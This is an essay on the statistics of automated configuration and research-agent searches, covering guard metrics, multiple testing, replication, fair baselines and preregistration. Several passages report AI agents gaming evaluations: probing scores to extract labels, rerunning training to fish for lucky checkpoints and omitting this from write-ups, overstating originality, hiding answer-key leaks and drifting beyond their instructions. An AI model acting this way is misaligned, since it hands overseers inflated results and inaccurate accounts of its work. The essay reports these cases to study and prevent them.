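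The Pareto front leaves the final choice to a person, and it rules out fewer configurations as metrics are added. Among 100 configurations with unrelated scores, about five would be on the front with two metrics, and about 44 with five. Noise also puts some configurations on the front by luck.

The last option is to withhold some metrics until the search ends. Selection can't inflate these metrics, because the search didn't use them to choose configurations. But the team learns of a loss only after using up the whole search budget.

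### Why a guard metric becomes another target

Once a guard metric influences which configurations survive, the winner's curse also applies to it. Suppose 100 configurations all make the guarded quality one point worse, the largest allowed loss is half a point, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. About 11 of them will pass by luck, and the loop can keep whichever has the best search score. A fresh measurement of the winner would show a loss above the limit 89% of the time.

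An agent that reads the guard's results can also write its next configuration to satisfy the guard without protecting what the guard is meant to protect. Manheim and Garrabrant note that several metrics or restrictions behave much like a single one under optimisation. At Amazon, Chandran and colleagues gave their agent useful information by showing it additional metrics, but they still needed people to check the results between runs.

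It therefore makes sense to use some metrics as guards during the search and to withhold others. A withheld metric, like a test set, loses its value once its result guides another search. The same problem applies to the fire-model monitor, because each correction it sends the agent based on regional results reveals something about those results. After enough corrections, the regional scores would become targets too.

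### Optimising cost and accuracy together

Cost is one of the metrics that searches most often leave out. When Kapoor and colleagues re-evaluated agents on a set of coding problems, a simple strategy of retrying up to five times matched the accuracy of the best elaborate agent. One elaborate agent cost more than 50 times as much as this strategy.

Kapoor and colleagues then ran a search that included cost. The task was to find all the Wikipedia passages needed to answer a question. The usual tool, DSPy, raises accuracy by adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt, but every example makes each question more expensive. They searched for settings with high accuracy and short examples, varying the number and choice of examples, the formatting instructions and the randomness of the model's output. The search used 16 trials and 50 validation questions. They then tested the most accurate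 configuration on the resulting front on 200 other questions.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DSPy, worked examples | 47.0% | $0.384 |
| GPT-3.5 | DSPy, random search | 49.5% | $0.376 |
| GPT-3.5 | Joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.174 |
| Llama-3-70B | DSPy, worked examples | 62.2% | $0.661 |
| Llama-3-70B | DSPy, random search | 61.7% | $0.643 |
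| Llama-3-70B | Joint optimisation | 60.1% | $0.374 |

The search itself costs a few dollars. Compared with DSPy's version without a search, it pays for itself after about 1,300 questions.

With GPT-3.5, the new configuration was cheaper and at least as accurate. With Llama, it was 41% cheaper but about two points less accurate. Kapoor and colleagues call the accuracy similar, but whether a two-point loss matters depends on the user.

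A default set-up can sometimes be improved on both score and cost. *ParetoSaddler* (2026) searched for better instructions and tools around an agent, and evaluated the results on simulated worlds that the search had not used. The agents selected in two separate searches scored between 61.4% and 62.9% at 44 to 47 cents per task, while the default agent scored 56.2% at 78 cents.

When no configuration has both the best score and the lowest cost, the user has to choose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran research agents three times on each of 36 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, at $89.9 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.663 at $16.5. GLM-5.2 was between them on both score and cost, so all three were on the Pareto front. When only the best of the three runs was counted, GPT-5.5 scored higher than GLM-5.2 (0.772 against 0.757) and cost half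 as much, so GLM-5.2 was no longer on the front.

### Error rates with five metrics

Testing several metrics changes the chance of a wrong conclusion, and the direction depends on the rule. Suppose a configuration has no effect on any of five independent metrics, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding an improvement. If one improvement is enough to claim success, the chance of a false success is

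$$1 - 0.95^5 = 22.6\%$$

The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% among the metrics. Testing each at 1% brings the total back to 4.9%.

Requiring all five metrics to improve removes the problem, because a single metric without a true improvement has at most a 5% chance of passing. But this rule misses real improvements. If all five metrics truly improve and each test has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting its improvement, the chance of detecting all five is

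$$0.9^5 = 59\%$$

Raising the power across all metrics together to 90% requires about 98% power on each metric, which takes about 60% more data. Loosening the 5% significance level would require less data, but the FDA rejects this when a drug has to succeed on several outcomes.

Metrics from the same runs and examples are rarely independent. The correlation between their errors is what matters here, and the table assumes it is the same for every pair of metrics.

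| Correlation between errors | False success, any of five | All five true improvements detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6% | 59% |
| 0.5 | about 17% | about 71% |
| 1 | 5% | 90% |

Perfectly correlated metrics behave like a single metric. If the metrics' errors tend to go in opposite directions, both rates can be slightly worse than under independence, but the chance of a false success never exceeds 25%, and the chance of detecting all five never falls below 50%.

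### How much loss a guard metric may allow

A guard metric doesn't have to improve, so requiring a significant gain on it would be too strict. But accepting any configuration that shows no significant loss is too lax. Small or noisy evaluations rarely detect significant differences, so a team could pass every guard by using too little data.

A non-inferiority test avoids both problems. The team first sets a margin $\Delta$, the largest loss it would accept. The guard passes only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies above $-\Delta$, the rule that the European medicines regulator, the EMA, recommends for comparing drugs. With a margin of one point:

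| Estimated change | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 | Passes |
| −0.2 | −1.7 to 1.3 | Fails, because the evaluation is too imprecise |
| −0.7 | −0.9 to −0.5 | Passes, although the metric did get worse |

Halving the margin requires about four times as much data. For Kapoor and colleagues' Llama result, 200 questions would be too few for a two-point margin. If the two versions gave different results on a fifth of the questions, the interval from one run would extend about six points in either direction.

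*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines these tests to decide whether to release a change. At least one success metric must improve significantly, and every guard metric must pass its non-inferiority test. No metric may get significantly worse, which rules out the last case in the table. The experiment must also pass validity checks.

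Only the success metrics need a stricter significance level, because any one of them can trigger a release. Adding guards can't make a false success more likely, but it makes rejecting a good change more likely, so every test needs more power. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated this rule with five success metrics and five guards, at 80% power for each. When a change truly improved the success metrics and harmed nothing, all five guards passed only 33% of the time with independent metrics and 77% with a correlation of 0.99. With independent metrics, the full rule approved the change 25.5% of the time. Planning for more power and correcting the significance levels raised this to 86%.

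These rates apply to a single configuration chosen before its results were seen. If a search tries 100 configurations that have no effect and accepts any that shows a significant improvement on at least one of five independent metrics, it will accept about 23 of them. The final tests therefore need fresh data, including the tests on guards that the loop has already applied.

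## Repeating the experiment after the search

Running the winning configuration again gives a score that wasn't used to select it. But researchers use "replication" to mean several different procedures, and a gain can persist in one but not in another.

### What each kind of repeat can establish

| Repeat | What a success makes unlikely | What a failure may mean, apart from a false gain |
|---|---|---|
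| Same code, same seed | A misreported number | Hardware that isn't fully deterministic, or a missing file |
| Same code, new seeds | A lucky seed | Too few seeds to detect a real gain |
| New code, written from the description | A bug or undisclosed step behind the gain | A bug in the new code, or a vague description |
| Another scale or model | A gain confined to the original conditions | Settings that need retuning |

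Rerunning the same code with the same seed reproduces a lucky result as readily as a real one, so it can confirm the reported number without showing that the improvement is real. Running with several new seeds averages out luck in the starting weights and the order of the training data, but it doesn't remove bugs or luck in the choice of validation examples.

Rewriting the code from the method's description removes bugs in the original code. Bertran and colleagues' agents did this from short prompts. If the scoring code is also rewritten, bugs in the original scorer are removed too.

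A repeat at another scale or on another model can fail for more reasons than a repeat with new seeds. A researcher who sees a gain in one run, moves straight to a model ten times larger and finds no gain can't tell whether the original gain was due to chance or existed only in the small model. Running new seeds at the original scale first would answer that, usually with much less compute.

### How many seeds a confirmation takes

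Suppose a researcher runs the winner and the baseline with $n$ new seeds each and compares the two averages. If single runs have noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at significance level $\alpha$ detects a true gain $\delta$ with probability $1-\beta$, its power, if $\delta$ equals $z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}$ standard errors, where $z_p$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. Solving for $n$ gives

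$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the earlier worked example, the winner of 100 configurations had an observed gain of 1.25 points, of which only 0.45 was real, and the noise was 0.4. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.4^2 \times 2.8^2}{0.45^2} \approx 12.4$$

The researcher needs 13 seeds for the winner and 13 for the baseline. With Karpathy's five-minute runs, that takes a little over two hours.

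A researcher who believed the gain of 1.25 would put that number into the formula instead and get 1.6, which rounds up to two seeds each. With two seeds, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the observed difference must be at least 0.78 to be significant. If the true gain is 0.45, that happens only about one time in five. The formula treats the noise as known, and if the researcher has to estimate it from the same four runs, the chance drops to about one in ten. With 13 seeds, having to estimate the noise matters much less, and adding one more seed makes up for it. The researcher will therefore most likely drop a configuration that really was better. If the test does succeed, the new estimate will be at least 0.78, still far above the true gain.

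It is safer to plan from the shrunken estimate, or from the smallest gain worth having. The number of seeds needed rises quickly as that gain shrinks. Confirming a gain of 0.2 points would take 63 seeds for each configuration, and 0.1 points would take 252. If the baseline already has a very large number of runs, its average is almost free of noise, so the winner needs fewer seeds. In the example, it would need only seven.

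The formula also assumes that all of the noise is independent between runs. If half of the noise variance came from how well a fixed set of examples happens to suit the winning configuration, an error with a standard deviation of 0.28 points would remain however many seeds the researcher ran, and removing it would require new examples.

### Thirty search methods and five runs each

Comparisons between search systems rarely have 13 runs per system. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* that earlier work commonly used three. They studied harnesses, the rules for choosing which earlier program an LLM revises next. They compared 30 harnesses with a baseline that always revises the best program so far, on 12 combinations of four LLMs and three mathematical problems, such as packing circles. Within a combination, every harness had the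 same number of LLM attempts per run. For each combination, they ran each of the 30 harnesses five times, and the baseline 100 times with the two smaller LLMs or 30 times with the two larger ones.

The strongest harness revised the best program 80% of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. In 91% of resampled comparisons, its best results beat the baseline's on at least seven of the 12 combinations. The p-value was 0.023, so a paper that tested only this harness could have reported a significant improvement. But it was the best of 30, and Holm's method, the usual correction for multiple tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raised it to 0.678. The complete recipe of the evolutionary system OpenEvolve had the lowest score, beating the baseline on at least seven combinations in only 3% of comparisons.

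With only five runs each, this result can't show that the harnesses are equally good. Gupta and colleagues also argue that the best harness depends on the problem and the LLM, partly because some harnesses beat the baseline significantly on single combinations. The test they use for single combinations is too lenient. It resamples sets of five from the baseline runs and measures how often their best score at least matches the harness's best. With 30 baseline runs, a harness passes at the 5% level exactly when its best run beats all 30. If the harness is no better than the baseline, one of its five runs will still be the best of all 35 with probability 5/35, or one in seven. With 100 baseline runs, the false-positive rate is about 9%. The test over all 12 combinations doesn't have this problem because it shuffles runs between the harness and the baseline.

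Gupta and colleagues also simulated a strategy that starts 12 harnesses, drops the weaker ones at three checkpoints and finishes one. It averaged 85.75%, against 84.35% for five full baseline runs, with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error is small because they resampled their stored runs 100,000 times. It describes how precisely they calculated the average for those runs, and most of the harnesses had only five runs per combination. Every pruning schedule they reported beat the baseline, which is encouraging, but only replication with new runs could show how much of the 1.4-point advantage recurs.

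### Giving the baseline the same tuning

Running more seeds doesn't help if the baseline has poor settings, because every baseline run uses them. Suppose an agent invents an optimiser and tunes it for 200 experiments. It will probably beat an older optimiser left on its default settings, even if the two would perform equally well with the same amount of tuning.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and papers on its rivals typically claim speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Many of those papers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. When Wen, Hall and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, AdamW trained a model with 100 million parameters up to twice as fast, which matches the top of the range typically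 claimed for its rivals.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers in the same way. For each optimiser, they varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. They defined the speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimiser needed. None of the ten had a speed-up above 1.4 times.

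Using identical settings for every optimiser would not have been fair either. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, works best at about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimisers halfway through training can also mislead, because their loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls.

The paper on Soap tuned AdamW separately and claimed a speed-up of 1.4 times, the claim closest to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured. The paper on Sophia also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it is with proper shuffling. In the new tests, Sophia gave no significant speed-up on models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Rerunning the original code with new seeds could not have exposed the shuffling fault, because every run would have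 had it.

The speed-ups shrank further with larger models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Muon was one of the best rivals on small models, but after the longest training at 1.2 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98% on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for the model trained with AdamW.

This decline may come partly from tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the optimisers Muon, Soap and Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the settings changed with model size according to certain rules. Wen, Hall and colleagues had predicted the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and they checked the prediction with a full sweep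 only for AdamW. If the predicted settings suited Muon less well, its measured speed-up would be too small. The two studies leave open what happens at larger scales, but neither supports a twofold gain over a properly tuned AdamW.

For a configuration search, equal tuning means tuning the baseline with the same search method and number of trials, then running the best configuration from each search on new seeds, because both search scores will be inflated. If the advantage over the baseline disappears, the tuned configuration may still be worth using, but its new idea was not what made it better.

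### A method that failed on a production model

Anthropic has published one of the few cases in which researchers took a method from an agent search through several of these tests. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model's labels serve to train a stronger one. AI safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The metric was the performance gap recovered,

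$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_{\text{student}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training with the weak model's help, and $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means that the wrong labels did not reduce the strong model's accuracy.

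In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 on the same task in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, so here too the baseline was tuned less. The result shows what a large search can achieve, but not how well the earlier methods would have done with the same effort.

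The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that this made the test set "a validation set". In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the model from the best one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also extracted correct labels by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers found that only a very strict limit, about ten submissions over hundreds of hours, suppressed such tricks.

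The stronger evidence comes from tasks the search had not used. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions in mathematics and coding, retuning the hyperparameters but not changing the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

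The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

It isn't clear which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective, but the technical report describes a method that estimates how likely each weak label is to be correct, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the report is right, the method that scored 0.97 has never been tested on a production model. The failure is also hard to interpret, because the method needs the strong model to have clear preferences between answers before training, and the researchers could get only weak ones from Sonnet 4. They suspect this was because they asked the model to choose A or B in a single token.

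In August 2026, Anthropic reported better results from a follow-up on ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For a production model, the researchers avoided assuming that results would carry over from a smaller model by having agents search on the production model itself, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours the agents tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The winner of such a search still needs fresh tests because it was chosen as the best of many.

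### What agents claimed in InnovationEval

Repeating the experiment is especially important when the agent that ran the search also writes the report. InnovationEval, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, measures whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper it has never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

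Both agents reported improvements. When Owen and Bye checked, they found that Fable 5's technique improved nothing. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when they compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method within the task.

Much of the difference came from repeated runs. When Fable 5 and Sol stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training to get a lucky score, much as the agents at Arcadia Impact had resubmitted the same work. The transcripts show that both Fable 5 and Sol recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only briefly, and only for some of the metrics. Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

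The write-ups also presented the techniques as more original than they were. They described the mechanisms in detail but did not make clear that these had little effect or came from existing work.

The experiment also shows that when an agent fails to reproduce a gain, the fault may lie in its implementation. Some newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 received its text in a separate run, but none of them matched the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra came closest among the newer models by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, which it did not disclose. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several negative experiments. InnovationEval has so far used only one technique, so it can't show how common such failures are.

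### How well agents check one another

Agents could still be useful as checkers, since checking a result is often easier than producing one. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a preprint by Ahmad and colleagues in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories worked for twelve weeks on a shared preprint server. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, deposited the code and data, reviewed one another's work, and founded a journal.

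Agents that audited the studies recalculated the main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Recalculation is a weaker check than even an exact rerun, because it relies on the output files being correct. In one study submitted to the journal, a script replaced failed attempts with the right answer, so recalculating the accuracy from its output would have given the same inflated figure.

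An agent serving as the journal's editor found that fault by reading the code. The editor checked three submissions within 15 minutes, and in all three the code did not match the claims. In another submission, the program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, a different agent audited its own submission, discovered leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

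Referees that read only the text were much worse at telling faulty drafts from corrected ones. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly discussed the problem.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data.

| Referee's rating of the criticism | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
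|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

The referees' ratings were somewhat informative, since major criticisms were more than twice as likely as minor ones to overturn a conclusion. But an author who relied on the ratings alone would have wrongly abandoned about half of the conclusions that drew a major criticism and wrongly kept a fifth of those that drew a minor one. Running the code settled cases that reading the text could not, though the scripts may contain mistakes and tested only problems that a referee had thought of.

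Interpreting the results was harder for the agents than checking the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect existed. In the worked example, a test with two seeds per configuration would miss a real gain at least four times in five, so a null result would be weak evidence that no gain exists. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. One graph presented a group of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

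Two Gemini models compared the agents' papers with human preprints in a blinded test, reading only the text, and scored the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for experimental rigour. Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. This is weak evidence for such a process, because when the researchers tested 21 other set-ups of text-only judges, every one failed a basic check that used text with its words scrambled.

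About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents from the same model family tended to miss the same errors. A checker built on another model may catch more of them. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from a different model family reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper. Fujimura reports five such studies, and each produced a paper whose results others can recompute. Outside AI reviewers then judged the papers to be at or near workshop standard, but they read only the text.

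## Preregistration and complete records of the search

Retesting the winning configuration can become another search if the researcher tries three metrics and two datasets, reruns any test that looks unlucky, and then picks which result to publish. Preregistration removes that choice through a dated commitment to hypotheses, measures and decision rules, made before the confirming data exist. It doesn't record how many configurations the agent tried before the winning one or how it found that one, so the search also needs a complete log.

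### An exploratory search with a confirmatory test

Exploratory work generates ideas, and confirmatory work tests an idea written down beforehand. A test's 5% error rate holds only if the choice of what to test did not depend on the test data. A configuration search breaks that condition hundreds of times, which is harmless as long as nobody presents its scores as the result of a test. Once the search has stopped, the winning configuration is fixed, and testing it on new data and new seeds can be confirmatory.

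The work then goes in this order:

1. Search freely and log every trial.
2. Freeze the winner, including its code, settings and data preparation.
3. Register the test somewhere that records the date.
4. Run the test once.
5. Report every registered outcome, good or bad.

Some choices are worth registering even earlier. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form. Before training any model, researchers fill in the first part with the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the data splits, the metrics and the baselines. Before opening the test set, they fill in the second part with the final method, including its hyperparameters and seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes to the first part.

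The first part stops researchers from changing the question to suit the results. Hofman and colleagues give the example of predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be nearly 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both on validation data and kept the first could confirm its accuracy on unused test data, and readers would still overestimate how predictable reposts are.

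### 2,430 versions of one experiment

Vaccaro (2026), in the ICML paper *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how many choices can lie behind one result. The paper is about behavioural experiments in which researchers treat an LLM as the participant and study how it judges, negotiates or decides. These experiments have a lot in common with searches for better configurations, which the paper does not cover.

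The example is anchoring, people's tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number and a lower one after seeing a low number. Vaccaro tested for it in nine LLMs, with three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers:

$$9 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 = 2{,}430$$

Each combination got an anchoring index, where 0 means no effect and a positive value means the estimates moved towards the anchor. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The LLM scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all anchored like humans and present them as a robustness check.

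The spread probably exaggerates the freedom a careful researcher has. Each combination used only one of the five questions, and averaging over all of them would narrow the range. Some of the variation must also come from real differences between the nine models, which the simulation doesn't separate from noise. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether LLMs anchor.

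Researchers who use the paper's template register the exact model version, the sampling settings, the full text of every prompt, and the rules for handling refused or malformed answers. They also register the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule. They disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. If they plan to check robustness across several models, they list every model beforehand and report the results for all of them.

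Most of this also applies to configuration search. If a configuration includes an LLM, the record needs the model's exact version, because a provider can change the model behind a name. The pilot history corresponds to the trial count, and the list of models corresponds to the held-out axes.

A configuration search can hold data back and preregister only the test on those data. It can't meet Vaccaro's requirement to fix the whole design before collecting any data, because a search agent writes each configuration in response to earlier scores. Vaccaro sets that requirement because a behavioural experiment usually has no test set, so the plan has to cover everything.

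### An economics search with a full log

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, adapts Karpathy's autoresearch to economic research. It keeps the written instructions (called the contract in this version), the fixed evaluator and the single script that the agent may edit. The evaluator gives the script only past data. A log has a row for every attempt, with its score, a one-line description and its status (kept, discarded or crashed).

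After the search, the researcher scores the final script once on a holdout, data that the agent never had.

Shin tried this on a problem in forecasting. Every quarter, professional forecasters predict the euro area's economic growth, and the task is to combine 23 such forecasts into one. The simple average is hard to beat, because estimating better weights from little data introduces errors. A method called peLASSO, which Shin and Francis Diebold published in 2019, drops some forecasters and pulls the weights of the others towards equality. The 2019 paper found good values for the method's two settings only in hindsight. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to find a rule for choosing them from past data.

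The score was the root-mean-square error over 65 quarters ending in 2016. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments. The agent kept 149 and discarded 504, and the other eight crashed. Shin put together the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended. The table gives each method's error divided by that of the simple average, so lower is better.

| Method | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
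|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best average of up to six forecasters (2019 paper) | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.932 |
| Run 1, 232 experiments | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Run 2, 228 experiments | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Run 3, 201 experiments | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 2 cut the error by 49% in the search but by 19% on the later data. Run 3 went from 19% better than the simple average to 9% worse. Luck explains some of these losses, but the later period also includes the pandemic, which changed the conditions.

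The evidence that the first two runs found something real is weak. Their one-sided p-values on the full holdout are 0.177 and 0.127, and Shin warns that a test on 36 quarters has little power. The reported errors also imply that the four quarters of 2020 account for about 87% of the simple average's total squared error, so the full-period comparison depends mostly on that one very unusual year.

Run 3's failure is uncertain too. Shin rebuilt the dataset from current sources and scored the methods again. Run 3's relative error was now 0.962 over the full period, slightly better than the simple average, but 1.205 without 2020. The method's pass or failure therefore depends on whether 2020 counts. Shin reports both versions, but the protocol, unlike a registration, doesn't require the researcher to say beforehand which one decides.

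### What the log shows and what it can't prevent

Under the contract, the agent had to tune peLASSO without combining it with other methods, and to try "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. All three runs drifted away from the original task.

Run 2 drifted furthest from the task of tuning peLASSO. It ranked the forecasters by their recent accuracy, took the median of the best ones and then corrected for their latest error. Without that correction, its relative error on the holdout rises from 0.811 to 0.990, so nearly all of the most impressive result comes from a step unrelated to tuning peLASSO. A version from Run 1 that did tune peLASSO, using ordinary cross-validation, was 3% worse than the simple average. The search found a promising forecasting method but did not answer the question in the contract.

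Run 3 stayed closer to peLASSO, but by experiment 138 it gave a fifth of the weight to a second method. Blending improved the search score, but two earlier versions without blending did better on the holdout, at 1.005 and 1.020 against 1.089 for the blend.

A reader can see all this from the log, but keeping a log didn't prevent it. Software can check which file the agent edited, but enforcing a ban on combining methods requires understanding what the code does. Any script that runs gets a score, even if it breaks the ban.

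Claude may also have learned from its training data how the euro area's economy did after 2016, and so favoured methods that suit those years. Shin therefore calls the holdout a guardrail rather than a proof. Testing on data from after the model's release would remove this doubt. An agent with internet access could also download the holdout data, so Shin suggests cutting off access during the search.

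Another weakness is that the agent writes the log itself under the contract, so it could score a script and leave it out. It would be safer for the evaluator to write the log, much as Gencay's trading system logs every backtest through one function. The public archive holds the logs and the final code but not every discarded script, so outsiders can't rerun most of the logged scripts. Saving the discarded scripts too would take almost no extra effort.

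Even a complete and accurate log covers only one search. A team that runs ten searches and publishes three of the logs has hidden most of its trials, though every row it published is accurate.

### Evidence from psychology

Most evidence on the effects of preregistration comes from comparing published studies in psychology. Researchers were not randomly assigned to preregister, and those who choose to may be more careful than their colleagues or may test riskier ideas, so all of the differences below are correlations.

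The largest difference is between ordinary papers and registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan and the journal commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) found a positive result for the first hypothesis in 44% of 71 registered reports, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of this gap must come from the journals' promise to publish, because ordinary journals reject many negative results and authors never submit others.

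*The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found a median effect, measured as a correlation, of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in the rest, but it did not match the studies by topic. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) left out registered reports and paired 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same years. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. Vaccaro nonetheless cites this paper among the evidence that preregistered studies have smaller effects and more null results.

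Preregistration can't do much if researchers don't follow their plans. In *The Uptake of Preregistration*, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026) examined 2,006 papers in sports science. Among papers with a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 45.5% of those that were preregistered and 56.7% of those that weren't. The researchers call this difference negligible, but their measure of effect size comes out low partly because so few of the papers were preregistered. More worryingly, in 69% of the preregistered papers with a hypothesis, the registration contained either no hypothesis or a different one.

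Preregistration seems to help most when someone outside the team checks the plan, but this is a guess because these studies cover different fields and measure different things.

### Machine learning's own trials

Machine learning researchers have tried registered reports on a small scale. Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues ran a workshop at NeurIPS 2020 (*The pre-registration experiment*, 2020) where authors submitted a plan without results and carried out the experiments after acceptance. They hoped to weaken the incentive to beat the best published score and to get more negative results published.

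PMLR's proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues repeated the format in 2021 and invited some of the first year's authors back to speak (*The pre-registration workshop*). The computer-science bibliography dblp lists only three papers in the second volume (*2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual*, 2021). The workshops showed that reviewers can judge a machine-learning paper before it has results, but they could not show whether fewer of the reported gains were false, because they had no comparison group.

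Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two-part form. In 90-minute sessions, the students predicted depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 possible predictors. If the form hadn't made them choose between classification and regression, several would probably have tried both and kept the better one. Halfway through, one student came to prefer another way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one.

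At the end, the researchers asked the six students what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three described changing the model and then going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. Six students are too few to show how common this mistake is, and nobody measured whether the form made their results more accurate. But people can evidently fill in the form without understanding its purpose, and an agent that treats a disappointing test score as feedback would make the same mistake much faster.

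### Objections

Anyone who doubts the result of a cheap experiment can run it again, but rerunning the published configuration does not show which others were tried and discarded. There are many of these because each one is cheap to try. Some researchers still see no point in registering cheap experiments. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who write that if an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be".

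A dishonest team could run the test first and register it afterwards. The search has to come before registration, so only the test data need protection. Someone outside the team can hold the test data and release one score, or the team can collect the data after registering. A team could still register many tests and publish only the one that worked. With 20 useless configurations and a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$. Readers can see that a team has done this if a public registry lists all of its registrations.

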